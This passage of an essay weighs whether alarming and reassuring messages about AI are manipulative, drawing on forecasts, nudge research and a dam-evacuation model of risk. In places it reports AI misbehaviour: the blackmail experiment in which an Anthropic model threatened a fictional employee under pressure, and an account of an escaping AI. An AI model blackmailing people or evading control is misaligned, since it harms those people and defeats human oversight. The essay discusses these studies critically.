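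None of this suggests they were manipulating anyone. People who only wanted to soothe the public would have had no reason to name two specific tasks at which AI could prove them wrong.

### "Effectively proven wrong"

Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, was much less careful. In a Twitter post quoted in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, he called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

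Disappointing progress can make a forecast of AGI less likely to come true, but it can't be proven wrong until its date passes. Suppose a geologist says a volcano will probably erupt within three years. If it is still quiet after nine months, the people living below it can reasonably worry a little less. But a mayor who tells them the geologist has been proven wrong is mistaken, because more than two years remain.

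The word "imminent" also makes Krishnan's claim vague. According to the post that quotes him, people who say AGI isn't imminent often mean, when pressed, only that it won't arrive very soon, yet they make policy as though it were decades away. Even if they are right that AGI won't arrive next year, that doesn't give Congress a reason to ignore it for the next twenty years.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people were tempted to make a similar mistake. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* calls the release botched and warns that it could give Washington a false impression that progress had stalled. Narayanan and Kapoor gained readers from the disappointment, but told them they might have misunderstood the thesis, which doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They added that a breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. That makes the thesis harder to test, but it was honest of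 them to reject support based on a bad argument.

In Krishnan's defence, he said he would write about the subject separately, and a short post can't contain a whole argument. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to industry, notes that he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz until November 2024. His former job is a reason to check what he says, but it doesn't show that he disbelieved it. However, his post contains nothing to check, whereas readers who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor can look up the sepsis tool or count the hours people spend using AI.

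### What experts and the public expect

Many people who aren't trying to reassure anyone think AGI is a long way off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The survey asked how likely more than half of the panel was to agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

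The median expert thought this 80 per cent likely. If it did happen, they expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039. Superforecasters also said 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039. The forecasters evidently don't think AGI is imminent, but a 20 per cent chance within 13 years doesn't show that it won't come soon.

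A panellist can't calm the public much by skewing one answer among hundreds, so the forecasts are probably sincere. They may also be too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same panel's median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these famous mathematical problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. This suggests that the experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, although an early success doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast.

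The experts on the panel also gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, and another 35 per cent chance that it would matter more.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, compares the company's staff with American adults. In August, 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so ignorance of today's models doesn't seem to explain the difference. Anthropic's employees may know more about what is coming, but they have also staked their careers on rapid progress.

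The question was about ability, not danger, so low expectations are not evidence of calm. In an earlier Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans (2026), 64 per cent said they feared that people would lose their jobs to AI.

### The five questions

*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say so and explain why. The title is more misleading than the contents, because someone who hears only the title could easily conclude that nothing needs to be done. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, admires the label but expects people to misinterpret it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been better in an ideal world.

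The calm about an AI takeover in "AI as Normal Technology" follows from its premises, and the paper also raises concerns about inequality and surveillance. The paper was too relaxed about control, as the events of 2026 showed. Krishnan's certainty never fit the evidence.

Krishnan and the two academics, Narayanan and Kapoor, are open about who they are. The academics have a newsletter named after their thesis and a book on it planned for 2027, which gives them a reason to keep defending it, but they disclose both.

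They put little pressure on people who disagree. They write, with a mild sneer, that only people in "the Silicon Valley bubble" could call their view sceptical, but they have also debated their critics in public and were working with some of them on a joint statement. Krishnan's words "distraction" and "harmful" put more pressure on dissenters, especially coming from the White House.

Narayanan and Kapoor give readers more reasons they can check than anyone else in these cases who plays down the danger of an AI takeover, and critics have found real weaknesses in those reasons. Their argument would become manipulation if they hid evidence that they knew would change readers' minds. If they had surveyed hospitals, found that most were letting untested AI choose treatments, and published only the story about the sepsis tool, every sentence in the essay could still be true, but they would be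 presenting a case they knew to be unusual as typical. There is no sign that they have done anything like this.

Other people could misuse Narayanan and Kapoor's work more easily. A lobbyist opposing a law on reporting AI incidents might tell legislators that AI is "normal technology, according to Princeton" without mentioning that they support incident reporting.

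## Whether alarm and reassurance are judged by the same standard

A lobbyist who quotes Narayanan and Kapoor selectively is doing much the same thing as a campaigner who describes a frightening experiment selectively, but people may not judge the two equally. The eight cases so far all involve messages that lower concern about AI or oppose rules on it. Their results on the five questions are as follows.

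| Message | False or misleadingly incomplete? | Does the emotion fit? | Source or aim hidden? | Penalises dissent? | Reasons the audience can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is inevitable | Yes, when a forecast becomes advice and leaves out joint restraint | Resignation goes further than the evidence | No | Seldom | Yes in the essays, no in the slogan |
| Regulation lets China win | Usually | Some fear of China fits, but it is no reason for calm about AI | Mostly not; the American Edge Project is an exception | Yes, by questioning loyalty | Many in Anthropic's paper, few elsewhere |
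| Build American AI's influencer posts | Yes | Some worry about China fits, but the script gives no evidence | Both | Slightly | Almost none |
| Candidate advertisements | Yes, for voters who care about AI policy | They play on feelings about Trump, not AI | The aim is; the source takes some tracing | No | None about AI |
| Delay costs lives (Andreessen) | Yes, it counts only the deaths on one side | Guilt, before he has shown that delay is wrong | No | Yes, by guilt and scorn | Some in the June essay, few in the manifesto |
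| Warnings are a cult, science fiction or marketing | Often | Suspicion sometimes fits; contempt doesn't | No | Yes, more than in any other case | Some from the fuller critics, none in the labels |
| Developers' assurances | Yes, to varying degrees | Too calm | No | Hardly | Few |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | No, apart from the title | Mostly, though it was too relaxed about control | No | Hardly | Yes, many |

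The most common fault is leaving out half of a comparison. Andreessen leaves out the people a delay might save, and Barnett and colleagues leave out joint restraint.

Concealment and pressure rarely occur in the same message. Andreessen and Sacks, who are the harshest toward people who disagree, sign their names, while the sponsors who hid behind mothers on Instagram were pleasant. The pleasant tone makes sense, because a hidden persuader needs the audience to like the messenger. A person using only the covert influence account would therefore clear Andreessen, and one using only the pressure account would clear the candidate advertisements.

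Whether a message gives reasons that people can check varies as much within a case as between cases. Anthropic and the people behind stopsb1047.com both warned about China, but only Anthropic gave readers enough detail to argue with. Length explains part of this. A speaker with thirty seconds can't present much evidence, but usually has time to say where to find it.

### Two charges against alarm

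In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Weiss-Blatt (2026) calls the documentary *The AI Doc* "misleading and manipulative." In the film, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks experts whether AI will end the world. He interviews the heads of three leading AI companies, two enthusiasts for faster progress and several critics of AI's present harms. But the worst predictions come first, and reviewers complained that he rarely pushes back.

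Weiss-Blatt's best evidence concerns an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models blackmailed a fictional employee. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, answers, "No, it learned to do that on its own." According to Weiss-Blatt, Anthropic's researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Ladish may be right that nobody trained the model to blackmail people, but viewers who don't know how hard the researchers worked will overestimate how readily the model does it. The invented parents' leaflet about the escaping AI likewise left out the testers' instruction.

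Her other examples are less clear. Connor Leahy, an adviser to campaigns for strict limits on AI, says in the film that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false because laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI. Most of those laws barely cover development, which Leahy was talking about, but SB 53 does regulate it and was in force when the film opened, so his claim was an exaggeration at best. She also objects that the film presents Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of the technology industry, as standing between the two camps, although his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction. That funding is relevant to how far viewers should trust him.

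Weiss-Blatt's own methods can be questioned in the same way. She introduces Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic," and she ends by warning that China is "racing ahead" while Western filmmakers make documentaries like this one. But the ridicule and the talk of a race with China don't make her wrong about the blackmail scene.

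David Sacks made a much broader charge in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he said public distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex," a network of billionaires connected with effective altruism. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research, so the two charges are not independent.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on making elite institutions take extinction risk seriously. This spending is evidence of an attempt to persuade, but not of its success. If the campaign had manufactured the public's distrust, extinction would probably be prominent among the public's worries, but the Seismic Foundation found that it ranked last. Willison (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades. Amodei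 has an interest in denying that his own warnings are to blame, but his explanation fits the Seismic Foundation's finding better than Sacks's does.

Sacks's charge covers a whole movement, so it is easier to test on a single message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about the same blackmail experiment, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder," based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He told fellow creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion."

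| Message | False or misleadingly incomplete? | Does the emotion fit? | Source or aim hidden? | Penalises dissent? | Reasons the audience can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | Yes, on the blackmail experiment | Some fear fits, but the film encourages terror with little questioning | Partly, if viewers take Harris for a neutral | No sign of it | Some, since it names people and experiments |
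| Spartz's new title | Yes, for anyone who reads only the title | "Murder" is too strong a word for an experiment in which nobody died | No | No | Yes, for viewers who go on to the paper |

Like most of the reassuring messages, these leave out relevant facts. They put less pressure on dissenters than Andreessen does, although other alarming messages, such as those calling developers murderers, apply a lot. Two examples can't show whether alarm is generally more or less manipulative than reassurance, especially since critics had already singled out the film and the eight cases are in the first table because they also looked open to a charge.

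### Judging a method by its cause

People seem to judge a method of persuasion partly by whether they like its purpose. The best evidence comes from research on nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing their costs much. For example, an employer nudges staff to save by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, described five nudges in neutral language to 462 American adults. They randomly paired each nudge with either a liberal or a conservative example. For instance, one nudge, telling people what others in their situation do, was presented as a way to get either more low-income people to claim food assistance or more high-income people to claim tax breaks. The researchers told participants to set the example aside and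 rate the technique in general, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was.

Participants could not judge a technique independently of the example. Very liberal people rated a technique 0.62 standard deviations more favourably when the example was liberal, and very conservative people rated it 0.26 standard deviations more favourably when the example was conservative.

In another experiment, 355 adults read the same example of automatic pension enrolment, under a law that the administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama had both enforced, but each participant heard about only one of the two administrations. Very liberal people were 0.51 standard deviations more favourable when they heard about Obama, and very conservative people were 0.60 more favourable when they heard about Bush.

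Experience in government didn't remove the bias. Among 107 senior state and local officials, the bias was 0.73 standard deviations for the very liberal and 0.85 for the very conservative. The estimates for 48 city mayors were larger, but that sample was too small to be very confident in them. When the researchers left out the partisan examples and the presidents' names, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally.

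Tannenbaum and his colleagues recommend showing people applications from both sides of politics, because earlier research suggests that a side-by-side comparison helps them discount a biasing detail. The swap test lets a single reader make the same kind of comparison.

Disagreement about AI crosses party lines. An official at the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing." Party loyalty may therefore matter less in judgments of messages about AI, but Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that people's ratings of a nudge varied with their attitude to its particular goal or sponsor. A similar bias about AI would follow people's views on AI, whatever their party.

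Profit also affects these judgments, though less than one might expect. *Tainted nudge* (Alempaki, Isoni and Read, 2023) reports seven preregistered experiments in Britain. In one, 312 people read about a fictional university that changed the default dinner for its students. One group read that the new meals were healthier. A second read that they were healthier and also cheaper to provide, so the university could pay its senior administrators more. A third read only about the savings and the higher pay.

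The extra profit lowered people's ratings of how moral the healthy change was by 0.67 standard deviations, but they still rated it 0.68 standard deviations above the change made purely for money. In later experiments with an investment company, where clients also gained money, profit lowered ratings less, and the effect mostly disappeared for morality and support.

Lying about the motive did more harm to the organisation. In three experiments, the organisation cared only about saving money. It either admitted this or pretended to care about health, and the meals were healthier only when it pretended. On average, people judged the organisation no more moral or well-intentioned when it lied and served healthier meals, though they were slightly more willing to support the change. This suggests that an AI company opposing a law would probably attract some suspicion by saying "This would cost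 us a great deal, and we also think it would make nobody safer", but less than if it claimed to care only about the public and this turned out to be false.

Nonprofits may face a stricter standard than companies. Alempaki and colleagues cite research in which people accepted a company asking for a small favour before a large one to raise money for charity, but objected when a nonprofit did the same. In their own experiment, participants judged a commercial and a public hospital similarly. In Dekker's 2024 master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, 100 Dutch respondents also found an energy-saving campaign about equally manipulative whether it came from the government or an energy supplier. Dekker's sample was small and unusually well educated, so the question is open.

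None of these experiments used messages about AI. Alempaki and colleagues also made no predictions about how manipulative a nudge would seem, and they put the manipulativeness ratings in a supplement. Their main results are about morality and support.

Research on AI messages has mostly measured whether they persuade. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to comparing alarming and reassuring messages. In July and August 2026, the firm played focus groups a script in favour of safety rules and a "techno-optimistic" script, and members turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. Many didn't believe the optimistic claims about health, food and the economy. The first safety script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives. When the firm used the Hugging Face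 hack instead, people stopped seeing the dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering."

This suggests that whether people call a message fearmongering can depend on evidence as well as allegiance. But Engagious was looking for an effective message, doesn't name its client, and reports no ratings of how manipulative either script seemed. It also calls the optimistic arguments weak, so its audiences may have been comparing a good script with a bad one.

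Other studies had no reassuring message to compare. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), some participants read articles about severe risks from AI, and the researchers measured how far their views moved. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares had co-written. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. A survey of this kind can't show whether the newcomers learned something or were simply easier to persuade.

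### Dowding and Oprea's conditions

People's sense of fairness shifts with the cause, so a test that doesn't mention the cause would help. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea have developed one from Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion. They hold that influence is manipulative unless it meets two conditions.

1. Suitable reasons. Speakers must offer reasons that they themselves think support the conclusion. These need not be their only reasons, or even their main ones.
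2. Testimonial honesty. Speakers must intend to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide information that bears on their intentions.

This is less demanding than Dowding's earlier version, which he designed for people trying to reach the truth together. A recovering alcoholic can now recommend a local brewery's beer over a big manufacturer's without manipulating anyone, provided he thinks supporting small breweries is a good reason to choose it. A campaigner whose main fear is extinction can likewise talk about jobs if she thinks the threat to jobs is a good reason for the law she wants, but she can't hide her main aim if it matters to her audience's decision.

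The firm Engagious advises campaigners to start with people's present worries about AI, such as jobs and harm to children, and then use the credibility they gain to introduce catastrophic risks. This approach is harmless if the campaigner believes both parts of the message, but manipulative if she thinks the worries about jobs are nonsense and mentions them only to get people to listen.

For nudges that give people no reasons, Dowding and Oprea suggest asking how embarrassed the nudger would be to disclose the nudge honestly. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying that it keeps the fruit at eye level because it wants people to eat more of it, but a party that had redrawn electoral districts to keep itself in power would be unlikely to announce that.

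The same exercise works on messages, by imagining what each sender would have to disclose. Build American AI would have to tell its audience something like this: it paid a mother to say she had just learned about China, because they trust her more than they trust the group. Leading the Future would have to tell voters in Utah that it praised Ben McAdams's fight against MAGA because it liked his views on AI. Spartz would have to tell his viewers that he put "murder" in the title because "blackmail" didn't get enough views. He more or less said this on stage to other creators, but not to his viewers. Narayanan and Kapoor could disclose nearly everything without embarrassment, and they have already done so.

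Dowding and Oprea also argue that governments and businesses should be judged by the same standard. If it is manipulative for a public cafeteria to arrange food so that people choose salad, it is manipulative for a private one to arrange food so that they choose the most profitable pudding. They are answering Mark White, who thinks manipulation by business is more acceptable because customers can go elsewhere, because businesses don't claim to know what is good for people, and because everyone expects it. They reply that customers can escape only if they notice the manipulation and have somewhere better to go. They add that it would be odd if trying to help people made a nudge worse, and that customers' wariness doesn't improve the manipulator's intentions.

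They want the same criteria for deciding whether something is manipulation, but they leave room for different verdicts on whether it was justified. The two cafeterias need not be morally equal, since a nudge that makes people healthier has something in its favour that a nudge towards pudding lacks.

The argument carries over to AI because neither of its conditions depends on whether a message is alarming or reassuring. Its weakness here, as with Noggle's view, is that it doesn't count a sincere but careless speaker as manipulative. People who want a stricter standard for one side are usually concerned about the consequences of being wrong or the speaker's position.

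### Money, inside knowledge and the burden of proof

Some people would judge reassurance more harshly because the AI industry has more money and power than its critics. That gap has narrowed, since Public First Action has raised sums comparable to Leading the Future's. Since 2025, the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. Sacks, who complained about the doomers' money, has launched his own AI super PAC.

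A rich speaker can repeat a misleading claim until everyone has heard it, and an official can frighten a company that needs contracts. Those are good reasons to watch the rich and powerful closely, but they apply to particular speakers, and rich speakers aren't always the reassuring ones. Anthropic is rich and issues warnings, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who write from a university and in a newsletter, play down the danger of an AI takeover.

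Hidden money should therefore count equally on both sides. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, relays a Semafor report that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC News about the reporter who wrote a story. The reporter's pay came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms for several months. The Future of Life Institute partly funds the centre, and the story mentioned the institute. Neither the fellowship nor the complaint shows that funders dictated the story or that anything in it was wrong. But anyone who wanted Build American AI's name on the Instagram posts should also want readers of that story to know about the fellowship.

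Access to inside information is a better reason to hold a speaker to a stricter standard. If the head of an AI company says that her agents can't escape, outsiders can hardly check, so she should look at the logs before she speaks, which a volunteer handing out leaflets can't do. The same duty applies when a company raises an alarm, as Anthropic did about Claude Mythos, since most people had to take that warning on trust. Altman dismissed it as marketing, but, according to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to that too. Unless the tools differed importantly, he should judge both restrictions by the same standard.

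The burden of proof is harder to assign. One common view is that whoever imposes a risk on others must first show that it is acceptable, which would put the burden on developers. Andreessen and others think the burden belongs to whoever wants to restrict people's freedom to build things, which would mean legislators. Both views have some merit, because a company that releases a dangerous model and a legislature that delays a useful one both affect people who haven't consented.

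Both sides must be honest, whichever one has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and the defence need not prove anything, but the defence still may not forge an alibi. Similarly, if a legislature required developers to prove that a model is safe, campaigners against the model would still be wrong to misdescribe an experiment.

### The harm that fear can do

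Fear can hurt people even when the speaker is honest. After the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of what people were saying about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such thoughts "do have consequences," according to Fortune (2026). An earlier case supports his point better than the attack does. In November 2025 a co-founder of Stop AI, a Bay Area protest group, disappeared after allegedly assaulting another member and renouncing nonviolence, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. In an article the next month, Weiss-Blatt blamed apocalyptic rhetoric and quoted the co-founder as saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on earth.

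He co-founded the group, so its slogans may have expressed his views as much as they shaped them. The group also told the police, warned the AI companies and expelled him, as one would hope of people who believed in their commitment to nonviolence.

Such cases justify careful wording but not false reassurance. Altman himself didn't ask for calm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing after the attacks, "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified."

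False reassurance can hurt people, as the British government's experience with BSE shows, but its harm is harder to see than that of false alarm. It can come from something that was never done, such as a safety test that a legislature didn't require. People who judge messages by the injuries they can trace will therefore tend to be too hard on alarm and too easy on reassurance.

There is still a case for choosing where to give people alarming information. A Fortune (2026) commentary on Amodei's August remarks points out that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising and put it in the briefing before take-off. Every passenger gets the briefing, so this isn't concealment. An AI company could likewise fairly run cheerful advertisements if its customers were sure to get the unpleasant facts somewhere else.

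### When a small chance is enough

The most serious argument for being more lenient towards alarm is that missing a danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm. Suppose engineers think a dam may break, and the town below must decide whether to evacuate. Evacuating unnecessarily would do less harm than staying if the dam broke.

Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, *M* the loss from a missed danger and *p* the probability that the dam breaks. *F* and *M* count only the loss beyond what the right decision would have caused. If evacuating causes a loss of 1 and a flood with everyone at home causes a loss of 20, then *F* is 1 and *M* is 19, because evacuating before the flood would still have caused a loss of 1.

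Evacuating is a mistake only if the dam holds, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Staying is a mistake only if the dam breaks, so on average it costs *pM*. The town should evacuate if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the rule is to act if

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

With *F* = 1 and *M* = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. If the engineers put the chance at 6 per cent, the expected loss is 1.14 from staying and 0.94 from evacuating, so the town should leave. The evacuation will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, since the dam will hold 94 times in 100. A warning that doesn't come true is therefore poor evidence that the person who gave it was dishonest, or even mistaken. This matters to people who have warned about AI for years and are told that nothing has happened yet.

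The rule doesn't always favour caution. A month of safety testing might do little harm if the alarm proved false, but a pause of several decades could lose a great many of the lives Andreessen worries about. If *F* rises to 19 while *M* stays the same, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The threshold also rises if the precaution is less effective. If evacuating would prevent only half the loss from the flood, it would avoid a loss of 10 and cause a loss of 1, so *M* falls to 9 and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. An accelerationist and a campaigner can both accept the formula and still disagree about every number in it.

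The difference in losses may also justify requiring more care from whoever gives the advice that would do more harm if wrong. With the original figures, an engineer who hasn't inspected the dam risks a loss of 19 by saying "stay" and a loss of 1 by saying "leave." The town could reasonably require a more thorough inspection before anyone declares the dam safe. A hospital whose patients might die on the journey might want a thorough inspection before anyone says "leave."

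The rule does not justify misreporting *p*. Suppose an engineer believes the chance of a flood is 2 per cent, but says 20 because a flood would be so terrible. The town evacuates, with an average loss of 0.98, when staying would have meant an average loss of 0.38. She has counted the harm of a flood twice, since the town had already allowed for it by setting its threshold as low as 5 per cent.

A mayor who wants to avoid panic can do the same damage by understating the risk. If he believes the chance is 8 per cent and says it is 1 per cent, the residents stay, at an average cost of 1.52 instead of 0.92. In both cases the residents apply a sensible rule but make the wrong decision because somebody gave them a false number.

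Residents also differ in how much harm each mistake would do them. A frail man for whom the journey itself is dangerous might put *F* at 6 and keep *M* at 19, which gives him a threshold of 24 per cent. At a true chance of 8 per cent, he should stay and his neighbours should leave. If the engineer says 30 per cent to make the neighbours hurry, the frail man leaves too. By exaggerating, the engineer makes the residents' decision for them, when an honest estimate would let each of them decide correctly.

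The best excuse for exaggerating a risk is that people ignore small probabilities, so an engineer who thinks there is an 8 per cent chance of a flood has to say 30 per cent to get the response that 8 per cent deserves. This may sometimes be true, but she could instead explain why 8 per cent is reason enough to leave, by saying, "A flood is unlikely, but I would leave, because leaving is a small inconvenience compared with being caught in one." A mayor who thinks people panic too easily could also use her excuse to say 1 per cent. The town would then hear 30 per cent from one of them and 1 per cent from the other, and could not tell that both believed the risk was 8 per cent.
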